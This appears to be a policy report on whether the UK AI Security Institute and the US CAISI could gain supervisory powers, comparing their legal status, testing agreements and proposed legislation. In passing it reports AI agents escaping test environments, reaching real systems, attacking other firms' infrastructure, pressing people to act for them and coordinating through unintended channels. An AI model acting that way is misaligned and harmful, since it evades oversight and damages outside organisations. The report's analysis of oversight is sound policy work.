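# Whether AI safety and security institutes could become supervisory authorities

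## What is an AI safety institute, and what does a supervisor do that it does not?

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research the risks those models pose. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often before the public can use them, and advise governments and developers on what they find. Neither can compel a developer to act, so they cannot order a company to hand over a model or to withhold one that it knows has a dangerous flaw.

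A supervisory authority, such as a bank supervisor, has continuing legal powers to obtain information from firms, inspect them, order changes and penalise those that refuse. Companies are releasing AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems, and these agents are beginning to interact with one another. This has raised the question of whether AI safety institutes could become similar authorities.

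### How the institutes arose

The British government set up the first institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between developers, governments, researchers and the public on a voluntary basis. The government created it partly because the companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests related to national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

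In the same paper, the department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

The US government announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Other governments followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 several agreed to link their institutes in an international network. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan, often set up with British help.

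The institutes' names have changed more than their powers. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's title. (The OECD policy register's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), dates the change to January and attributes it to a broader mandate.) In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Within two weeks the centre had a third name, which is the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page still lists one of the centre's 2026 assessments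 under CAISI, and this report keeps that abbreviation because it is clearer.

### Five roles

Talk of "regulating AI" tends to blur five jobs that a public body might do.

A researcher and evaluator finds out how something behaves and reports the findings. A consumer association does this when it buys washing machines, runs them until they break and publishes the results, and it can influence manufacturers only through publicity. Most of the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is of this kind. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. AISI also draws on this work to advise ministers. At the end of November its two directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

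A standards body writes specifications. The British Standards Institution publishes one for the three-pin plug, which British manufacturers have to follow only because separate safety regulations require them to. CAISI does some of a standards body's work, since NIST tasks it with helping industry develop voluntary standards.

A certifier checks a particular product or firm against a standard and vouches for the result, a process called conformity assessment. A garage does this when it gives a car its annual roadworthiness test, but it neither writes the test's requirements nor has the power to stop drivers on the road. Someone must also check that the garage is competent to run the test, and formal recognition of that competence is called accreditation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI models used in critical infrastructure, and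 that the UK Accreditation Service then certify the firms that meet them.

A rule-making regulator decides what firms are legally required to do. ABC News compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national vehicle safety standards. The highway agency is an evaluator when it tests cars and a regulator when it sets standards, so a body that starts out testing is not barred from doing more.

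Once rules are written, a supervisor checks whether each firm follows them and can act if it does not. In England, for example, a council's food officer may enter a restaurant kitchen unannounced, check that the fridges are cold enough, read the records and take samples, and then return for further inspections. The officer can serve a notice that gives the owner a deadline for fixing a fault. If the kitchen poses an imminent risk to health, the officer can shut it at once, subject to a court's confirmation, and the council can prosecute an owner who refuses to comply.

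### A ladder of powers

Since one body can hold several of these roles, it is more exact to ask which legal powers it has. Seven matter here, in rough order of how far they reach into a firm's affairs:

1. Ask for information. The firm may refuse.
2. Compel information. The firm must answer questions, produce documents or report incidents.
3. Compel access to models and premises. Officials can run their own tests and look for themselves, instead of relying on the firm's account.
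4. Make binding rules for every firm of a certain kind.
5. Order corrections. A corrective order is a legally binding instruction to one firm to fix a specified problem.
6. Suspend or halt. Officials can stop a release, or take a product out of use.
7. Penalise refusal or breach, usually with fines.

The order of these powers is for convenience, and real authorities do not always follow it. A court can fine a company that no official has ever inspected. But the powers do depend on one another. An authority that cannot find out what went wrong can only guess at what correction to require. Without the power to penalise, the last on the list, it can do little more than ask for information, because a company can stay silent without consequence.

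AISI has the lowest level of authority. It has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and giving it that power would take legislation. CAISI is at the same level because its agreements with developers are voluntary, as NIST describes them, and so are the standards it helps write.

An institute can do a good deal through voluntary agreements. By May 2026, when CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert, a register of technology policy. But an institute can lose access when someone no longer wants the arrangement. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. AISI had no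 legal means of insisting on access, and the pressure had come from a foreign government with which it had no contract and over which it had no authority.

American policy in the same months also relied on companies' consent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had not published it. That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves.

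In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called for a UK regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On the ladder, these powers would amount to compulsory access, binding rules and at least the power to order corrections. The group praised AISI's technical capacity but wanted a dedicated regulator to hold these powers.

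### When agents deal with other agents

The discussion so far has involved one developer, one model and one official body. An agent ecosystem is a large population of AI agents, from different developers and operators, that act on one another and on shared services. Things can go wrong there in quite different ways, as a hypothetical case shows.

A shopper asks her AI shopping agent to buy an £80 pair of running shoes and to get her money back if they have not arrived by Friday. The agent runs on one company's model. The shop has told its customer service agent, which runs on a second company's model, to settle complaints quickly and to grant refunds of up to £100 without asking a human. The shopper's bank uses a payment agent that runs on a third company's model. When a customer reports that goods have not arrived, the payment agent waits an hour for a refund to appear, then reclaims the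 money from the shop.

On Friday the warehouse is running late. The shopping agent complains to the shop and reports the problem to the bank. The service agent grants a refund, which takes the usual two days to reach the account. The payment agent sees no refund within the hour, so it reclaims the £80 as well. The shopping agent then sees that the money is back but the shoes haven't arrived, and orders another pair from the same warehouse.

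For one customer this is a nuisance. If 50,000 customers are waiting on that warehouse, the shop has paid out £8 million on £4 million of sales, and many new orders will soon face the same delay. The shop's bank might well freeze its account, which would also hold up orders that had no problems.

It is hard to say whose failure this is, because each agent did what its operator had asked. All three models could have passed every pre-release evaluation, the testing done before the public can use a model, because the fault comes from the interaction between the bank's one-hour rule and the shop's two-day refund. The bank and the shop each made a sensible choice without knowing the other's, and the model developers wrote neither rule. An institute whose relationships are all with frontier developers would therefore contact the wrong companies.

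A supervisor would have to go further than an institute. It would need records from the shop, the bank and the maker of the shopping app, any of which might refuse a mere request, citing customer privacy or commercial secrecy. It might then order the bank to check for pending refunds or to suspend automatic claims for a weekend. No bank would want to suspend claims alone while its rivals' customers were still getting their money back. The supervisor would also have to know which agent did what. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list the ability to "identify, verify and trace agents' actions" among the critical subjects that remain underdeveloped.

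Existing law already covers much of this, but it leaves nobody in charge of the whole exchange while it is happening. Banks have supervisors, shops are subject to consumer law, and courts can divide the losses afterwards. That may be enough for failures that unfold slowly.

Recorded incidents support some of the worry. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security firm, had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. The developer, the tester and the victim were three separate organisations. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models, during a hacking test, had chained together flaws in its own systems and in those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases AI systems crossed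 the boundaries between firms, which shows that responsibility can be divided among several organisations. Neither case is evidence of the runaway exchange between many agents that the shopping example imagines.

### What a supervisor would need

A supervisor needs a statute, independence and capacity.

Statutory footing comes first because all but the lowest level of authority depends on it. A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature, rather than a minister's decision, fixes its existence, duties and powers. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department. The government created it by announcement, which does not give it the power to make a private company open its servers.

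Independence matters because a supervisor's findings will sometimes be unwelcome to the firm, and sometimes to the government too. CAISI's recent history is discouraging. Its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story that ABC News carried, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to suit the industry, while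 others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money, and both could be right. The centre's written mission also contains a conflict, since NIST expects it to evaluate American companies' models and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. AISI has recruited skilled technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. But both institutes hired for testing and research, and a supervisor also needs inspectors, lawyers and people to monitor thousands of firms' agents after release.

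Even a body with all three might lose some of the voluntary help that testers often depend on, which would be awkward to require by law. In one AISI test, eWeek notes, the institute switched off the filters that model providers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the most that the models could do. A developer has reasons to help arrange such a test when the tester can only offer advice. If the same officials could fine the company for what they found, its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the statute required, as late as the law allowed. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. But AISI lost its access in September even though it had no powers for a developer to fear. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though it may not want CAISI to have the power to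 fine it.

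## What is the legal status of the UK AI Security Institute, and what would a bill change?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of civil servants within a government department, and Parliament has never passed an act to create it. It therefore has no legal personality, which means it cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. When AISI agrees testing terms with a developer, the government is the British party.

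### What ministers can do without an act

British ministers need no new legal powers to hire scientists, rent computers, publish findings and ask companies for help, provided Parliament votes them the money. That covers nearly everything AISI does, but ministers cannot force anyone to help. In 1762 a secretary of state sent messengers to break into the house of a writer, John Entick, and carry off his papers. Entick sued, and in 1765 the court held that the minister's warrant was no defence, because no law authorised the search. A minister who sent AISI staff to seize a developer's model would also lack legal authority, unless an existing act covered the case.

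The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, shows how much difference an act makes. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets it demand information, inspect premises, order changes and issue fines. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations, it described its "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with both companies, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The two developers already have a British supervisor with most of the powers on the ladder, but it can use them only where personal data is at stake. It may therefore be unable to act if an agent breaks into a server full of source code.

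AISI's existence also depends on ministers. They have already renamed it, and they could merge it, shrink it or close it without a parliamentary vote on its future. They can also influence what it publishes. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter that its directors had sent him the day before, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Another prime minister could ask AISI not to publish something, and AISI would have no statutory duty to publish it.

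AISI probably now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, but this isn't certain. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. In October the Cabinet Office and AISI jointly published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, writes to MPs on Cabinet Office letterhead. But Narayan also has a role in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to him in September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she addressed the letter to both departments. The web page on which AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, posted their November letter still placed the institute in the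 abolished department. Because no act establishes AISI, ministers could move it to another department without changing any law about it.

AISI could supervise others without becoming a separate body, because a bill could grant either power or independence without the other. The Office for Product Safety and Standards has enforced product safety law from inside the business department, using powers that Parliament gave to the minister. An act of 2008 made the Climate Change Committee a legal person with a duty to advise, but the committee cannot order anyone to do anything. A bill modelled on that committee would make AISI harder to abolish, but its officials could still only make requests.

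### Two years of promises

Labour promised more than that before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). That year's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for legislation, contained a similar commitment. According to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. Ministers also spoke of putting the institute on a statutory footing. On the ladder, the manifesto pledge would have required the power to make binding rules, and presumably some means of penalising companies that broke them.

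In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government still agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the strongest models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also worked on compulsory tests before launch, which would have required a power to compel access to models, but that work lapsed. Twenty-one months after the government promised the consultation, Rough had no bill on frontier models to report.

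Parliament did give ministers one relevant power in the meantime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows them to make binding regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The power is narrow, and ministers had not used it when Rough wrote in October.

Some of the delay reflects a concern, which Narayan raised in published evidence to a parliamentary committee, that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is heading. The concern has some merit, since an act that defined a dangerous model by its size or training method might be out of date before inspections began. But Parliament often avoids this problem by putting the duties and powers in the act and leaving the technical detail to regulations or a regulator, so that it can be updated much faster. The concern is therefore more a reason to draft a bill carefully than a reason not to have one.

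Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. ITPro reported that Narayan said in early August that the government would look at compulsory testing if circumstances changed, but did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". Narayan also called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, but AISI lost that access for 17 days a month later.

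Onwurah wrote to the minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements applied when agents escaped from a test. Three days later, the government gave its fullest account of the summer's incidents in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The statement described agents that had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached real systems and tried to get people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have. That is closer to the agent ecosystem described in the previous section than to a single model misbehaving, although the agents do not appear to have come from many rival firms.

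The statement announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials would consider whether cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code should cover autonomous systems in more detail, and AISI would supply evidence. Narayan did not propose a bill on frontier AI or any new power for AISI.

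Two points in the statement are in tension with that choice. Narayan wrote that every organisation the agents had affected met its own country's cyber security standards, and that existing good practice for containing agents, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The failure therefore lay with the organisations running the agents, for which containment practice was largely advisory. One of them was AISI, which stopped the relevant work, investigated its own incident and published the results. The act establishing a supervisor could specify who investigates when the supervisor is at fault.

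Pressure for legislation then came from Parliament. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new act covering the whole AI supply chain. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator to set policy and monitor performance, "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Its powers would range from requiring firms to provide information to imposing penalties, and would cover far more firms than the few that AISI tests. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked about the government's approach, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but made no commitments.

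On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. As it stands, the bill would require operators of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for non-compliance, and would extend the rules to data centres and IT providers. If ministers added AI incidents, Britain would reach the second rung of the ladder, the power to compel information. But the announcement left open who would have to report, and to whom. The choice matters because requiring hospitals to report what an agent did to them would be a much weaker duty than requiring a developer to report what its agent did.

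In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this was a request because Narayan had no power to halt releases. The speech also recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that earlier laws had failed because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The history supports legislation more strongly than the speech did, because Parliament gave those four inspectors the right to enter a working mill, make rules with the force of law and punish owners who broke them. AISI has none of those powers, although it has over a hundred technical experts.

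### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee began its own inquiry the next day. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed parliamentary case so far for changing the law.

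The committee, whose members come from three parties, praises AISI's "invaluable work", which it attributes to voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent. It wants to protect and strengthen both. It also says that cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

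The guarantee of access had already failed when it was tested in September. Disclosure has gone better. The public knows about the summer's incidents largely because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them, but nobody knows how many incidents companies kept to themselves. The disagreement over safety is the hardest of the three. If AISI tests a model and concludes that its safeguards are too weak, it can argue with the developer, brief ministers and publish its findings, but a developer that still disagrees can release the model immediately.

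The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. It does not sort them by legal power, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Gap | Nearest power on the ladder |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Make binding rules |
| No statutory powers of access to models | Compel access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Compel access, for officials or approved outsiders |
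| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Make binding rules; order corrections |
| No proof of safety before release | Make binding rules; compel information |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Compel information |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Suspend or halt |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Make binding rules; suspend or halt |
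| Inadequate liability and redress | None; mainly a matter for the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None, though it helps officials learn what to ask |

The list covers nearly the whole ladder, though fines do not appear as a gap of their own.

The fourth gap, on what happens inside the company, is the most relevant to the events of 2026. Every incident in Narayan's September statement arose in a testing or development environment. A law that only required AISI to examine a finished model before launch would have come too late for all of them, and more testing without better containment would have created more opportunities for an escape. Rules on containment would have applied during testing and development, when the incidents arose.

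Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model itself for anyone to download. An order to withdraw such a model achieves little once thousands of people have copies, so any power to stop its release must apply before publication. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more and more open-weight models.

Companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and the committee describes these firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A British act could still attach conditions to what they sell or run in Britain, as data protection law does. It would have much less power over models that a company trains and uses only on its own servers in California, and the containment rules would matter most for those models. The final sanction would be to exclude a company from the British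 market, but this would also hurt British customers, and the company might decide it could accept losing their business.

To fill the gaps, the committee suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted legislation against known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these for a market of interacting agents, because it would leave firms to look for dangers themselves, while a targeted rule covers only dangers identified in advance. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974 to protect their workers, "so far as is reasonably practicable", including from hazards that no official has thought of.

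Even so, the duty would fall on AI developers, and no developer wrote the conflicting rules in the previous section's shopping example. None of the ten gaps concerns interactions between agents from different firms. The committee describes what supervising frontier developers would require, but a supervisor of agent ecosystems would also need powers over the businesses that deploy agents.

The committee's summary does not say which body should hold the new powers. It insists that decisions about which risks society should accept rest with the government, accountable to Parliament, and it states that AISI "is not a regulator". These statements, along with the committee's wish to protect the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on, fit a separate regulator better than a transformed AISI. That inference is not strong, because a description of AISI today does not settle what an act could make it.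 ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to oversee frontier models and enforce safety standards. The human rights committee's single regulator could be a new body or an existing one.

A select committee cannot bind the government. By convention ministers reply within two months, which gives them until about the middle of January 2027.

### The directors' letter and the Manchester Compact

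By then the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was focused on other countries. On 29 November AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter, and the next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that developers already use AI to build their next models, and that there are signs this is speeding up progress. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involved, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

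The directors were less tentative about existing defences. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same article attributes to their letter the remark that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations. This matters a little because the directors' quoted judgement on that point is more cautious than the Prime Minister's.

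The letter shows that AISI has considerable influence, but only as an adviser. Its advice helped to change the Prime Minister's public position within a day, which few regulators could hope to do. That effect depended on the Prime Minister's willingness to listen.

Burnham's response was to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will try to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would rest on four principles:

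- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

If governments turned these principles into law, they would need a power to compel information for the principle on openness and a power to compel access for the one on independent checks. The principle of control might need every power up to ordering a halt. For now, the principles are topics for negotiation, and Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". AISI's part is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the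 presidency. This is the work of a standards body, and AISI can do it without an Act of Parliament.

Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would accept them, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had become worried and felt that someone needed to intervene. They may well be sincere, since a company can want rules for everyone and still hesitate to open its own records before its rivals have to.

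At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He did not announce a bill on frontier models. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so their cooperation with the government remains voluntary. The government is pursuing international principles first and will legislate on frontier AI at home later, if at all.

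The case for this order is that, given where the companies are, rules Britain shared with the United States would reach developers that a British act might not. But it would make British policy depend on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs both the United States and China on board, and the G20 leaders' summit under Britain's presidency is not until November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. An international agreement also does not change domestic law in Britain by itself, so Parliament would still have to pass an act before AISI could demand a model under the Manchester Compact.

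## What does US law let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do?

Congress has never passed an act to create CAISI, just as Parliament has never passed one for AISI. But CAISI is part of NIST, which has had its own act since 1901, and CAISI's officials can use the powers in that act. The act gives NIST broad research powers but almost no enforcement powers.

### A measurement laboratory

In the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), Congress describes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" within the Commerce Department. Its staff keep the national standards of measurement, develop ways to test materials and systems, help industry make better products and advise the government. Their power to certify mainly covers measuring instruments and reference materials. For example, NIST sells peanut butter with a certificate of its composition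 so that food laboratories can check their equipment, but nothing in the act lets NIST decide which peanut butter may be sold.

The act lets the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish its purposes, but those purposes are research, help and coordination. The director may also undertake activities "similar to those specified", but none of the specified activities resembles a fine. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars federal agencies from imposing a penalty or issuing a binding rule unless the law authorises it.

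Congress gave NIST specific work on AI in 2021. Under the U.S. Code's section on AI standards, NIST must support technical standards for AI and a voluntary framework for managing its risks. The director may also support research on auditing methods, on resistance to attack, and on "connections and dependences within and between systems", which describes agent ecosystems quite well. NIST may also build virtual testbeds, so its researchers could already simulate the shopping, service and payment agents that paid the same refund twice in the earlier example. They could publish what went wrong but could not make a bank change its one-hour rule.

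NIST has compulsory powers in one field unrelated to AI, the investigation of building failures. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST teams enter the site of a major building failure, collect evidence, and subpoena witnesses and documents. NIST has used the act to investigate that collapse and the 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida. The teams cannot punish anyone or require builders to follow their recommendations. Congress can therefore give NIST's investigators compulsory powers without making NIST a regulator. A similar act for AI would let officials demand the logs of an escaped agent instead of waiting for the developer's own account.

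### Why NIST values its lack of enforcement powers

NIST has long presented itself as a non-regulatory agency. Its staff see this as an advantage because companies may speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes NIST's experts as a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies because they work as partners. This praise comes from a political letter and cannot show how the companies would have treated an agency with stronger powers.

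Congress wrote the same reasoning into law for one NIST programme, which develops voluntary guidance on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies may not use information that companies share with the programme to regulate anyone. A regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company.

NIST's AI section contains no such protection. A developer that gives CAISI its test results has to rely on the terms of its agreement and on general confidentiality law. If Congress made CAISI a supervisor and left it inside NIST, Congress would have to decide whether to extend the cyber rule to AI. Extending the rule would prevent CAISI's inspectors from acting on what a developer had told CAISI's researchers, but without the rule developers might tell the researchers less.

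### How a Commerce secretary can remake the centre

The US AI Safety Institute was "established following" President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). The Commerce Department set up the institute inside an agency that already had the authority to do such work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The agency's existing authority helps explain why the institute continued.

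Five months later, at Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's name and mission, announcing this in a Commerce Department press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. But Lutnick, as reported by the government technology publication MeriTalk, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

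The centre's purpose changed. Under Biden, its task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, though it stayed in NIST, as a NIST presentation (2025) confirmed. Under its current mission, its evaluators are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems. A wave of mistaken refunds would not fit easily on that list, although NIST's wider AI mandate would cover it.

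A secretary could also close the centre. No statute sets out its responsibilities, including its agreements with developers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Congress did require NIST to work on AI standards, but it made measurement research and testbeds optional, so a secretary who ended the testing of frontier models would probably break no law. The centre's fiscal 2026 appropriation sets a ceiling but no minimum, because Congress provided "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The main restraint is Congress's control of the budget, because a secretary who shut an office that Congress had just funded would have to go back to the same members for the next budget.

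The executive branch has continued to reshape the centre since then. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

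The NIST Act leaves less room for that arrangement than it once did. It let the Secretary carry out NIST's functions through its director "and, if appropriate, through other officials" until 2007, when Congress deleted those words. White House officials can influence what the centre does, but formal decisions under the act, such as signing an agreement, still appear to go through the Secretary and NIST's director.

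None of these changes gave the centre new legal powers. Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, as quoted by the newspaper Eastern Mirror, does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An executive order could create such a requirement only if an existing act supplied the authority. A bill to write the centre into law cleared a House committee in June, but in late November NIST still said the centre worked with developers through voluntary agreements. No statute makes the centre independent of the Commerce Secretary, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department in a November story carried by ABC News.

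### What a testing agreement can require

In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, and courts often decline to enforce one. A judge would look at the wording rather than the label, but NIST announced these agreements without publishing their full text.

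NIST could use firmer agreements. Its act lets it enter into contracts, grants and cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results. NIST required members of the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024 to sign one of these research agreements. In 2022 Congress added "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many of the usual federal rules on contracts and grants. NIST may set any terms it considers appropriate, as long as they serve the purposes of its act and the company accepts them.

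A binding agreement could therefore require a developer to hand over each new frontier model 30 days before launch, keep records of the tests and report any escape within a day. If the developer handed over a model only three days before launch, the government could sue. But it would struggle to put a price on 27 lost days of testing, and a court order to hand over the model would probably come after the launch. CAISI could not fine the developer or stop the release itself. When the agreement expired, the developer could refuse to sign another.

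The agreement would bind only those who signed it, so it would not cover rival developers or the banks and shops that use AI agents. To obtain all the records in the refund example, CAISI would need a separate agreement with each company involved.

Agreements also restrict what the government can disclose. The law on cooperative research agreements protects a company's trade secrets and lets an agency keep some results confidential for up to five years. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority. These protections make companies more willing to share a model, but they can prevent CAISI from warning the public in detail about a flaw its testers have found.

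### How voluntary standards become binding

NIST can still influence companies that never sign an agreement, because other public bodies turn its documents into requirements. For example, NIST's Handbook 44 specifies how accurate a petrol pump must be, and most states have adopted it in their laws. A state inspector can therefore take a pump out of use if it delivers less fuel than it shows, whereas NIST staff who found the same fault could only report it.

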